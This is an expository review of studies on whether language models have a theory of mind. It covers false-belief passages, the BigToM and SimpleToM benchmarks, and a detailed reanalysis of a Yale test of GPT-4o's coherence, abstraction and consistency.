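GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and outsiders could not check much about them because OpenAI never released their weights or training data. The same problem affected a 2023 study by Sean Trott and colleagues, which gave twelve new false-belief scenarios to people and to one version of GPT-3. The model's answers depended on what the character knew, but less strongly than people's did. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the study with 41 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families.

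In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there to see it. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or an action, such as David looking for the wine. The researchers also varied which location was mentioned first and which last, and mentioned each exactly twice, so a model could not succeed by counting words or always picking the location mentioned last. Twelve scenarios, each in 16 versions, made 192 passages.

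The score compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two places as the next words:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge).

Scores are positive when the model favours the garage, which is correct if David was out, and negative when it favours the fridge, which is correct if he watched. A model counted as sensitive to what the character knows only if its scores differed reliably between the two cases, after allowing for the other variations and the number of models tested.

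Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) passed this test, all with a difference in the right direction. The average model chose the right place 56.4% of the time and the best 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3 in the earlier study, while people chose it 82.7% of the time. Size had the largest effect of anything the researchers measured, with each tenfold increase in a model's number of weights adding about eight percentage points. They also tested seven larger models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, though none scored above 73.4%. The 34% therefore reflects how many small models were in the sample and is not a good estimate of the share of language models in general that can follow a character's knowledge.

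Trott and colleagues also used the models to estimate how much of people's performance the statistics of language could explain. For every model, adding whether David saw the move to the model's scores improved predictions of people's answers a good deal, so the scores did not capture everything that drives those answers. The best model's scores accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. That figure probably understates the match, because 613 people each read one passage, and averages from only about three people per passage are noisy.

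These models set only a lower limit on what can be learned from text, since a better learner might get more out of the same words. Their results therefore don't show that people need something beyond language to understand false beliefs, though the researchers suggest that other factors may play a part. A perfect score would not have favoured word association over a theory, since a model that had learned a theory from text would also be drawing on the statistics of language.

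Both people and models favoured the original location more when the passage ended with "thinks" than when it ended with an action. Trott and colleagues suggest that "David thinks the wine is in the garage" is a hint that it isn't there, because a speaker who knew that David was right would more naturally say "knows". The verb's effect on people was at the 49th percentile of its effects on the 41 models, whereas what David saw had a much larger effect on people than on any model. People could therefore, in principle, learn the whole verb effect from text.

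Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models, some of them trained further to reason step by step. The word "thinks" made the models better at false-belief stories and worse at true-belief ones. After its initial training, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was right on 94% of false-belief passages with "thinks" but only 19% of the matching true-belief passages. It chose the original location 94% of the time when the character had missed the move and 81% of the time when the character had watched it. With an action verb instead of "thinks", those figures were 54% and 10%, so this model's answers depended much more on what the character had seen when the passage did not mention thinking.

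Further training to follow instructions weakened the pattern somewhat, and training to reason strengthened it. The result for reasoning models calls for caution because the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made endings, so the models could not reason before answering. Swapping the verb also changes the question from one about a belief to one about an action, so the word "thinks" may not be the only cause of the pattern.

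An intervention on activations supports the idea that the wording itself matters. For a smaller instruction-trained version of OLMo 2, the researchers computed the average difference between its activations on passages with "thinks" and on matched passages with an action verb. Adding this difference in the middle layers while the model read a passage with an action verb made it better at false-belief stories and worse at true-belief ones, much as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it made the model better at true-belief stories. The researchers computed the difference for each scenario from the other scenarios only, so the effect carries over from one story to another. This is close to the word-association account's prediction that an internal state follows the wording and shifts the answer regardless of what the character saw.

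The verb's influence alone does not show that a system lacks a theory, because people respond to it too. A reader who understands minds has good reason to take "thinks" as a clue. But the 13-billion-parameter model's answers are harder to attribute to a theory, because they depended far more on the verb than on the story.

### Belief questions beside questions about the world

A model may fail a belief question because it cannot reason about beliefs or because it has lost track of the story. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) tried to separate these explanations with StorySim, a program that generates stories in which characters move between rooms. The researchers fix a few key events and the program fills in the rest at random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the story before. The model's instructions include the rule that characters in the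 same room see where others go when they leave.

In the main comparison, each story had 100 events. The belief question had the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" and the matched question about the world was where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both questions had the same answer. A third version replaced the characters with objects that somebody moves.

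Every model did much better on the questions about the world than on the questions about beliefs. On the belief questions, GPT-5.4, which Getachew and Saparov tested in March 2026, scored only nine points higher than the far older GPT-4. The gap between the two kinds of question seems to count against the idea that models answer belief questions using only a general record of who was where. The models could often find the right event when the question described it, but they failed to use that event when the question was about a belief.

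The questions are not perfectly matched, though. The question about the world specifies which event to look for, while the belief question requires the model to infer that the relevant event is the last time the three were together. That inference takes some understanding of how people form beliefs, but it also takes a longer search through 100 sentences and through one mind's view of another. GPT-5.4 also missed 19 of the 100 questions about the world but answered the matching belief question correctly in 10 of those cases. This should rarely happen if answering the belief question always required answering the question about the world first.

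Reasoning models did well on simpler questions about one character's belief and less well on nested ones. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best model on the simpler questions and the worst on the nested ones, where it often named the first room in which the characters had met. A typical three-year-old would instead name the room Alice is really in. Some other failures did not involve wrong beliefs about beliefs. GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 sometimes ran out of space while retracing the story.

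### From a wrong answer to the absence of a theory

Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it memorised the small ones, and averaging the results into a 99% score would hide the most informative answer. This is a good argument against relying on averages. But someone who knows how to multiply can also get 213 × 261 wrong by forgetting to carry a digit.

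People do make such mistakes about minds. Adults got about one in six of Trott's short passages wrong, and the preschoolers who were each asked dozens of false-belief questions got some right and some wrong. People may even have trouble with the transparent container, since Pi and colleagues report that human participants also did relatively poorly on it in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues. One possible reason is that the altered story is oddly written. Writers don't usually mention that a character reads a label unless the label matters, so a reader may assume that Sam believed the label.

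A model's failure on a test can also be misleading. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 did badly at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that it could infer the right conclusion but was extremely conservative about stating one.

The relevant evidence is therefore the pattern of the mistakes. Someone who has the right theory but misses a step should answer correctly once given that step. This is roughly what happened when Pi and colleagues told GPT-4 that Anna recognises what is in the container. But the missing step was itself part of a theory of mind, so the result fits an incomplete theory better than a complete one that GPT-4 misapplied.

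A system might also have a theory that is wrong. Three-year-olds' below-chance scores suggest that they do, and GPT-3.5 was just as reliably wrong about Sam. Perhaps it had the principle that people believe labels whatever else they see. In that case its answers should be consistent with each other. If Sam believes that the transparent bag holds chocolate and is delighted to find it, she presumably loves chocolate. Yet GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as her belief and only 36% as what she loves eating, with popcorn at 58%. The second answer was also unstable. Ullman had first reported that "chocolate" came out ahead there too, and later traced this to an accidental double space in the prompt. This is only one story, but a system applying a wrong theory should not give a different answer about Sam's tastes because of an extra space.

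### From a right answer to a theory

A model may score well because it was exposed to the test in training, which researchers call contamination. This can take several forms, one of which is that the training data contain the exact questions. Keller and Eisenmann note that this was likely for GPT-4 and the published tests that Strachan and colleagues drew on. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs in that study, but it scored about ten points below people on a set of questions that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch.

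New questions don't remove the problem if the plot is familiar. Getachew and Saparov used StorySim to reproduce the classic version of the Maxi task, with two characters named Sally and Anne, and both GPT-4 and R1 scored 100%. On random stories of the same length, five events, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. The passages that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used are known to be absent from OLMo 2's training data, but they follow the same outline as the many published versions of the task. OLMo 2 may therefore have learned that the character in such stories usually looks in the wrong place.

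Altered stories also lose their value as tests once models can train on them. Ullman's and Kosinski's stories have been public since 2023, and developers can also train a model directly on similar stories, rewarding right answers. A current model that says Sam believes the transparent bag holds popcorn has therefore passed a much easier test than the one GPT-3.5 failed. Ullman foresaw this and declined to publish a program for generating more variations, because a model trained on its output could cover the likely examples without learning the principle.

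Even without contamination, a high score may come from a bias that suits the test. Llama 2 recognised faux pas better than people did, but Strachan and colleagues found that this advantage was illusory, possibly due to a tendency to attribute ignorance to everyone. Kosinski's controls guard against any single shortcut of this sort, but less well against a collection of them, such as one for characters who look inside a bag and another for characters who get a phone call. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study. They recommend that researchers test associative learning as a rival explanation, as animal researchers have long done, and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

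According to Kosinski, either the tests are valid and the models that pass them have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure theory of mind and psychologists should reconsider using them on children. Ullman rejects this dilemma because what a right answer shows depends on how else the test-taker could have produced it. A child has heard vastly less language than a model has read, so memorised stories are a much less likely explanation of the child's success. This answers the dilemma, but it doesn't justify Ullman's further advice to presume strongly that models have no theory of mind, at least for newer models, because an alternative explanation can be possible without being true. GPT-4's right answer to the story in which Mark phones John is hard to explain by the plot of the Maxi task alone.

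## From inferring a belief to predicting an action

People mostly want to know what Maxi believes so they can predict what he will do. Children find the belief and action questions about equally hard, but language models often get the belief right and the action wrong. Researchers can measure this gap with two large sets of stories.

### The barista and the oat milk

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built the BigToM test from a causal diagram in which a person's perceptions cause their beliefs, and their beliefs and desires together cause their actions. The researchers turned the diagram into a template with blanks for a setting, a desire, a perception, the resulting belief, an event that changes the situation, and an action to suit each outcome. GPT-4 filled each blank with one sentence. The researchers then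 assembled each of the 200 completed templates in 25 ways to make 5,000 test items.

In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a latte for a customer who asked for oat milk, so she fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The rest of the story stays the same, so any difference between a model's answers comes from what Noor saw.

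A forward-belief question asks whether Noor believes that the pitcher holds oat milk or almond milk. A forward-action question asks what she will do. If she missed the swap, she will make the latte with the milk in the pitcher, and if she saw it, she will go back to the fridge for oat milk. In terms of the forward model, the prediction is

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(belief | percept) × P(action | belief, desire),

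where the sum Σ runs over everything Noor might believe. The first factor on the right is what the forward-belief question tests, and the second is the principle that people act on their beliefs to get what they want.

A backward-belief question describes Noor's next action but not whether she saw the swap. If she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher, she presumably believes it is oat milk. This mental-state inference is harder because the answerer has to work out both what Noor saw and what she believes.

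### False-belief scores in 2023

The table gives scores for stories in which the character missed the change, and forward-action scores for stories in which the character noticed it. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the stories did not state the character's initial belief. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief | Forward action, change noticed |
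|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% | 53% | 98% |
| Claude (first generation) | 82% | 28% | 48% | 98% |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 36% | 50% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 19% | 45% | 97% |

Someone with a theory of mind who knows that Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk should have little trouble with the action. The story states what she wants, so the only thing left to add is that people act on their beliefs. Suppose that Claude first worked out the belief, which it got right 82% of the time, and then chose the action in a separate step that succeeded with probability q. With two options, two errors in a row would also produce the right action, so

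0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.28,

which makes q about 0.16. If Claude had simply lacked any link between beliefs and actions, it would have guessed, and q would be 0.5. Something was pulling it towards the wrong answer.

Claude probably based its predictions of a character's actions on the true state of the world. It chose the action that suited the facts 98% of the time when the character had noticed the change, and 72% of the time even when she hadn't. For example, it predicted that Noor would go back to the fridge, as she would if she knew what the reader knows. Three-year-olds make the same mistake about what Maxi will do, but they also get his beliefs wrong.

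The wording of the questions may also contribute. A belief question mentions belief and names both kinds of milk, while "What will Noor do?" gives no hint that her belief matters. Belief words can make models favour the false-belief answer regardless of what the character saw, but that explains little of the gap here, because GPT-4 and Claude also got 99% and 97% of forward-belief questions right when the character had noticed the change. The answer options may matter more. Fetching the oat milk gives the customer the right drink, and a chatbot trained to be helpful might choose what Noor ought to do. A few items are also faulty, but far too few to explain a drop of more than 50 points. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, dropped 50 of the 1,250 items they had selected because the story left out an event that the answer depended on.

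The backward scores need more caution because people also found these questions hard. They got 82% right when the character knew about the change and 72% when she didn't, even though their versions of the stories stated her initial belief. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to real uncertainty about whether the character had found out. Still, GPT-4's inferences about belief didn't match its predictions about action well. It predicted that characters would carry on as before in 81% of the stories in which they had missed the change and in 2% of those in which they had noticed it. If we treat those figures as probabilities and start from even odds, seeing Noor use the pitcher should make it about 98% likely that she missed the swap, but GPT-4 inferred the false belief only 53% of the time. This calculation is rough because the percentage of stories in which GPT-4 gives an answer isn't the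 same as its confidence in that answer for any one story. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a much more controlled test.

### Mouldy crisps in a closed can

BigToM's stories for its forward questions state outright whether the character notices the change. Gandhi and colleagues did this deliberately, because they regard mistakes about transparent containers as failures to understand perception and wanted to test what comes after perception. But it also lets a model rely on phrases such as "does not see". *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) removed those phrases.

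Their stories are two sentences long. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The reader has to realise that nobody can see into a closed can. The model then answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once the model is told that she paid, whether paying was reasonable. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and misconduct that nobody saw. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers accepted on every point.

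| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Most of these models almost always recognise that Mary doesn't know about the mould, yet they often predict that she will report it, and most usually call her decision to pay unreasonable. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent. The judgement scores are weaker evidence about theory of mind than the behaviour scores, because judging whether an action is reasonable requires a standard as well as a prediction. Someone might call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable because of how it turns out. But three leading models stayed below 30% on every wording of the judgement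 question that Gu and colleagues tried.

SimpleToM has a weakness that BigToM avoids. The character is always unaware, so the right answer to the mental-state question is always "no", and a model that tends to say "no" will look as if it understands. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, scored 91.8% on these questions, while the three-billion version scored 62.1%, and it seems unlikely that the smaller model understood minds better. Knowing that Mary is unaware of the mould is also slightly different from knowing that she believes the crisps are fine. Children in several countries grasp ignorance before they grasp false belief, so part of the gap may come from the step between ignorance and false belief rather than the step between belief and action.

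### Reminders and step-by-step reasoning

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of helping three models. One asked them to think step by step. Another added an instruction to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. A third put the mental-state question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt. Each cell gives the behaviour score, then the judgement score.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
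|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Think step by step about awareness | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Reminder and steps about awareness | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

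Extra reasoning alone helped little. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the snake was dangerous and that the neighbour would care about safety, and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control. Its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When prompted to think about awareness, it wrote that the neighbour did not know what was in the toolbox.

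### Results from 2025 and 2026

On BigToM's forward questions, the gap has largely closed, even for very small models. Hu and Zhu (2026), in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that three models with fewer than four billion weights got all or nearly all of them right. BigToM has been public since 2023 and its stories all follow one pattern, so these high scores may partly reflect training on similar material. When the character had a false belief, the same three models got only 40% to 46.5% of the backward questions right.

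SimpleToM has held up better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 64.4% on predicting behaviour, the same as Claude 3 Opus the year before, and OpenAI's o1 did much worse than its preview version. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) still found a large gap in three open models. Llama 3.1 8B was right about awareness 99.4% of the time and about behaviour 28.9% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged only 3.1% of the actions correctly.

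Published scores for newer models are less informative. Chung and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85.1% on their selection from BigToM and 49.7% on their selection from SimpleToM, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84.5% and 67.0%. These totals mix belief and action questions. They also can't be compared with earlier scores, because Chung and colleagues used a different selection and a different prompt. The same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in Gu and colleagues' study and scored 55.2% in theirs. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but used only the forward-belief questions from BigToM. The gap persisted on SimpleToM at least as far as GPT-5, and Saxena and colleagues, writing in October 2026, treat it as an open question whether frontier models still have it.

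### A missing principle or an unused one

When a model correctly identifies what Mary is unaware of but mispredicts what she will do, it may lack a principle linking her state of mind to her actions, or it may have the principle but use it only when something in the prompt calls for it. Saxena and colleagues call the first possibility capacity limitation and the second latent competence.

The effect of the reminders favours latent competence, at least for the better models. The reminders state that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but the model still has to work out what she would do. With them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.9% of the predictions right, almost exactly matching its score on awareness. The instruction to think about awareness provides even less information, because the model also has to work out who knows what, but it raised all three models' behaviour scores to between 87% and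 93%.

BigToM provides similar evidence. Gandhi and colleagues also tested models after showing them one worked example, in which monkeys tear a fisherman's net while he is away and he still believes it is in good condition. The example includes a belief question but no action question. After seeing it, the first Claude's forward-action score rose from 28% to 92% on false-belief stories and fell only from 98% to 96% on stories in which the character noticed the change. A single example without an action question is very unlikely to have taught Claude that people act on their beliefs.

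However, it could have taught Claude a shortcut. The false-belief stories behind BigToM's forward questions all contain a phrase like "does not see", and a model could learn to pick the option that doesn't reflect the change whenever such a phrase appears. Reminders may have a similar problem. A sentence denying that Mary knows about the mould may make a model less likely to choose the option that mentions mould, as the word-association account would predict. A good check would be to tell the model that Mary has found out about the mould and see whether its prediction reverses.

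GPT-3.5 looks more like a model without the principle. It was right about awareness in 36.5% of the SimpleToM stories, and when reminded of its own answer, it predicted behaviour correctly in 12.2%. Even if all those successes followed correct reminders, it used at most about a third of the correct reminders. Llama 3.1 8B falls in between, since a reminder raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2% in Saxena and colleagues' study. So the two explanations may be right about different models.

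They may also be right about different tasks. Saxena and colleagues tested three models on DynToM, which asks how people's mental states change over a series of scenes and offers seven or eight possible answers to each question. Even when given tables listing the characters' correct mental states, the best model scored only 42.2%, so having that information was not enough to answer reliably. But the models may have failed to follow the long and complicated questions, particularly gpt-oss-20b, whose score of 14.5% is close to guessing.

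For backward questions, Hu and Zhu argue that ordinary ways of generating an answer understate what a model can do. In their method, the model writes an answer and then repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, tending to keep versions to which it assigns a higher overall probability. The method gradually becomes more selective and never changes the model's weights. It improved performance most on false beliefs. In one story, Carlos doesn't know that a valve is already open and asks a neighbour to open it. The model reasoned that the request would be pointless if Carlos believed the valve was open, so he must believe it is closed, which is the forward model run in reverse. But higher scores did not always come with better reasoning. With a simpler version of the method, one model got 64.5% of the false-belief questions right while assuming that the character's beliefs change automatically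 when the world does.

Latent competence still falls short of an implicit theory on the Evans–Davies account, because the shared internal state should guide predictions without anyone writing the intermediate step into the prompt. Whatever state led GPT-4o to answer that Mary was unaware of the mould did not reliably shape the model's predictions of what she would do. People have similar lapses. Gu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly in which adults often made mistakes about objects that the person directing them could not see. An occasional lapse is compatible with having a theory, but GPT-4o went wrong on about half of a set of very short stories.

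A model might also work out what Mary knows only when asked about it, in which case it wouldn't represent her belief when predicting her action. Answers alone can't distinguish this from a failure to use a belief it does represent, which is one reason to look at activations, as researchers have done with BigToM's stories.

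## A test of GPT-4o for a coherent, abstract and consistent theory

Most tests of language models compare a model's answers with the right answers, so they can't easily distinguish a model with a wrong theory of minds from one with no theory. John Muchovej, Amanda Royka, Shane Lee and Julian Jara-Ettinger at Yale designed a test that might distinguish them. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, they base their standard on theory-theory's idea of a single set of principles for both predicting and explaining behaviour.

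They derive three requirements from this. A system's theory is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically when predicting actions, abstract if it applies across situations that look different but share a structure, and consistent if the system's predictions of actions agree with its inferences about mental states.

A system can pass the test with a wrong theory. If it predicts that people walk towards fruit they dislike and, when it learns that someone walked to the oranges, infers that he dislikes oranges, the Yale researchers would count both answers as evidence of a theory, because both follow from the same principle.

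### Fruit in a room and films at a festival

The test uses two small invented worlds. In ContainerWorld, a man called Jason stands in the corner of a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes at least one of the two fruits. GPT-4o receives all this information, along with the containers' actual contents, and has to predict which one Jason would open.

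There are nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents, which makes

9 × 3 × 9 = 243

configurations. The researchers gave GPT-4o all of them and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" as the next word of its answer.

In MovieWorld, Alex is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the language well enough to ask about the programme. One two-hour film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, so he can't see both. The films are action, romance or a mixture, and Alex has beliefs about them and likes at least one genre. Apples in ContainerWorld correspond to action, oranges to romance, the box to the early film and the basket to the later one, so every configuration in ContainerWorld has exactly one counterpart in MovieWorld.

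Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. He believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, but the reverse is true. We should expect him to cross the room to the basket, where he thinks the apples are. In the matching case, Alex likes action films and dislikes romances, and he wrongly believes that the early film is a romance and the later one an action film. We should expect him to wait for the later film. A system that predicted their actions from the facts instead of their beliefs would get both wrong.

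Now suppose Jason believes both containers hold apples. His beliefs and desires no longer favour either, so only the walk matters, and he should open the box. Alex should go to the early film, provided that waiting counts as a disadvantage.

### Agreement with a belief-desire-cost model

To test for coherence, the researchers wrote a simple program that predicts people's actions from their beliefs, their desires and the costs of each option. They also wrote versions that leave out one or two of these factors. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers agreed with each version, with values from a draft of *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

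| What the program uses | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87.24% | 60.08% |
| Beliefs and desires | 27.98% | 25.10% |
| Desires and costs | 65.84% | 48.97% |
| Costs only | 74.07% | 45.27% |
| Beliefs only | 0% | 0% |
| Desires only | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o agreed best with the full program in both worlds, and the researchers concluded from ContainerWorld that it may have a coherent theory of mind. The 87% agreement is less impressive than it looks because the full program answers "box" 85% of the time. Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he believes that the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does, which is true in 36 of the 243 configurations. A system that understood nothing about Jason and always answered "box" would therefore agree with the full program almost as often as GPT-4o did.

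However, we can work out from the same percentages that GPT-4o was doing something much better than that. The costs-only program always answers "box", so GPT-4o's 74.07% agreement with it means that it answered "box" 180 times and "basket" 63 times. It disagreed with the full program 31 times. Let n be the number of the 36 "basket" configurations that it got right. Its disagreements consist of the 63 − n times it sent Jason across the room needlessly and the 36 − n times it failed to send him when it should have, so

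(63 − n) + (36 − n) = 31,

which gives n = 34. The same calculation for MovieWorld gives 36 out of 36. (It assumes that every answer named one of the two options.) Always answering "box" would have got none of these right.

The program without costs makes no prediction in 171 of the 243 configurations, because Jason's beliefs and desires favour neither container. If the researchers counted these cases as disagreements, the program could score at most 72 out of 243, or 29.6%, which would explain both its low scores and the zeros in the table. On that reading, GPT-4o's choices break down as follows, where the near option is the box or the early film.

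| Option favoured by beliefs and desires | Configurations | Chose near option, ContainerWorld | Chose near option, MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 36 | 34 | 25 |
| Far | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 171 | 144 | 85 |

The researchers do not report this breakdown, which affects how their result should be interpreted. When beliefs and desires determined the answer, GPT-4o was right in 68 of 72 configurations in ContainerWorld and 61 of 72 in MovieWorld. Most of the fall from 87% to 60% comes from the last row, where only the walk or the wait favours one option over the other. In those cases, GPT-4o usually had Jason avoid the walk, but it split its answers almost evenly between Alex's two films, as if a 90-minute wait made no difference to him.

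The researchers interpret MovieWorld differently. They suggest that GPT-4o was attending to something more complex than cost but much less complex than beliefs, because its second-best match there was the program that uses desires and costs. This is hard to reconcile with its score of 36 out of 36 on the configurations where Alex's beliefs give him a reason to wait. Those configurations include every combination of actual films, so a system that ignored his beliefs would have had him go to the early film in some of them.

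### Walking 50 steps and waiting 90 minutes

If GPT-4o has one abstract theory, its answers in ContainerWorld should predict its answers in MovieWorld. The researchers measured this with a correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when there is no such tendency. For GPT-4o's predictions of actions, r was .48 (95% confidence interval .41 to .56). The researchers had hoped for a value close to 1 and concluded that the predictions are not abstract.

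But GPT-4o chose the near option 180 times when it was the box and only 110 times when it was the early film. With totals this different, the two sets of choices could have correlated at no more than .54, even if GPT-4o had chosen the box in every configuration whose counterpart made it choose the early film. This limit is approximate here because the researchers correlated probabilities, not choices. Still, it suggests that the .48 correlation mostly reflects how much less often GPT-4o chose the near option when it was a film.

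A single theory could easily produce that difference. The principle that people avoid needless burdens does not specify how large any particular burden is. Jason gets nothing out of walking 50 steps, whereas Alex could spend his 90 minutes having dinner. Someone applying the same principles to both men could predict that Jason will stay put and that Alex might do either. The researchers think the lower agreement in MovieWorld probably comes from the change from effort to time, but they still count it against abstraction.

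The worlds differ in other ways too. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, includes the prompts. In them, the man in the room wants a single piece of fruit, so a box of apples and oranges is as good to an apple-lover as a box of apples. Alex, however, has to watch the whole film. If he likes action and dislikes romance, he might well skip an action-romance and wait for a pure action film, and if he likes both, he might wait for the film that has both. The full program has him choose the early film in all 36 configurations of these kinds, so this difference could account for at most 36 of GPT-4o's 97 disagreements with the program.

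The same prompts ask which container the man "would" take fruit from but which screening Alex "should" go to. "Should" invites advice, and good advice might take account of facts Alex doesn't know. This could explain some of the 11 cases where GPT-4o sent him to a later film he expected to dislike. It can't be the main explanation, since GPT-4o never sent him to the early film when he had a reason to wait, whatever was actually showing.

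### Beliefs that match across worlds

The researchers also gave GPT-4o an action and asked it to infer the mental states behind it. In one version they gave it the desires and asked for the beliefs, in another they gave it the beliefs and asked for the desires, and in a third they gave it neither and asked for both. They also told it the actual contents or films each time. The correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds was .78 for beliefs, .18 for desires and .39 for the joint inferences.

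The .78 is the best evidence of abstraction in the study, and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's belief inferences may resemble an abstract representation. But a simpler process could produce the same result. If the box in the story holds apples, GPT-4o could answer that Jason believes it holds apples, and if the early film is an action film, it could answer that Alex believes it is one. Its answers would then match across the worlds even if it inferred nothing from what either man did. Researchers could test this by changing the action but not the contents and checking whether the inferred belief changes.

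The low correlation for desires also has more than one possible interpretation. Most people like both apples and oranges, whereas tastes in film vary more. An observer who knows this will draw different conclusions from Jason's choice and from Alex's, even when applying the same theory of mind to both, particularly when the choice itself reveals little. The correlation of .18 is therefore stronger evidence against a theory with the same expectations about everyone's tastes than against a single set of principles linking tastes to actions.

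### Working back from actions to mental states

GPT-4o might still have had a separate, narrower theory for each world, which would make it consistent within each world but not across them. The third study tested this in two ways, both of which compared GPT-4o with itself.

The stricter check uses Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer if it relies on its own predictions. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds oranges and the basket apples. GPT-4o gives the basket a probability of 0.9 if he likes only apples, 0.1 if he likes only oranges and 0.2 if he likes both. (These numbers are invented.) Jason goes to the basket. If the three desires were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes oranges is now

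(0.1 + 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.25.

GPT-4o's direct answer about whether he likes oranges should therefore be about 0.25. The researchers calculated an answer to every question this way and correlated the calculated answers with the direct ones.

In ContainerWorld, none of the three kinds of inference showed a positive correlation. In MovieWorld, Muchovej and colleagues report correlations of .57 for desires, .03 for beliefs and .13 for joint inferences.

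This is a demanding test, because it depends on what GPT-4o thought likely before it learned of the action. In the formula that Muchovej and colleagues give, the prior does not vary with the mental state that GPT-4o has to infer, which amounts to treating all desires, or all beliefs, as equally likely at the start. Neither account reports asking GPT-4o for its own priors. Suppose it assumes, reasonably enough, that 80% of people like both fruits and that 10% like only one or only the other. With exactly the same predictions as before, it should now give a probability of

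(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.65

that Jason likes oranges. The check expects 0.25, so it would treat 0.65 as a mismatch even though GPT-4o had been perfectly consistent.

A prior that stayed the same in every configuration would lower the correlation only somewhat, but one that changed with the contents could eliminate it. A tendency to presume that people's beliefs are true would introduce such a prior into belief inferences. It would also help explain why these inferences correlated so well across the worlds but at only .03 with GPT-4o's own predictions.

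### The looser check

The researchers saw that GPT-4o might rely on its predictions without following Bayes' rule, so they added what they call a validity check. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Alex likes action, dislikes romance and goes to the later film, and it infers that he believes the early film is a romance and the later one an action film. The researchers then look at what GPT-4o predicts someone with those beliefs and desires will do. If it predicts the later film, the inference passes, even if some other belief would have been more plausible.

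| Inference | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.55% | 81.13% |
| Desires | 57.60% | 83.45% |
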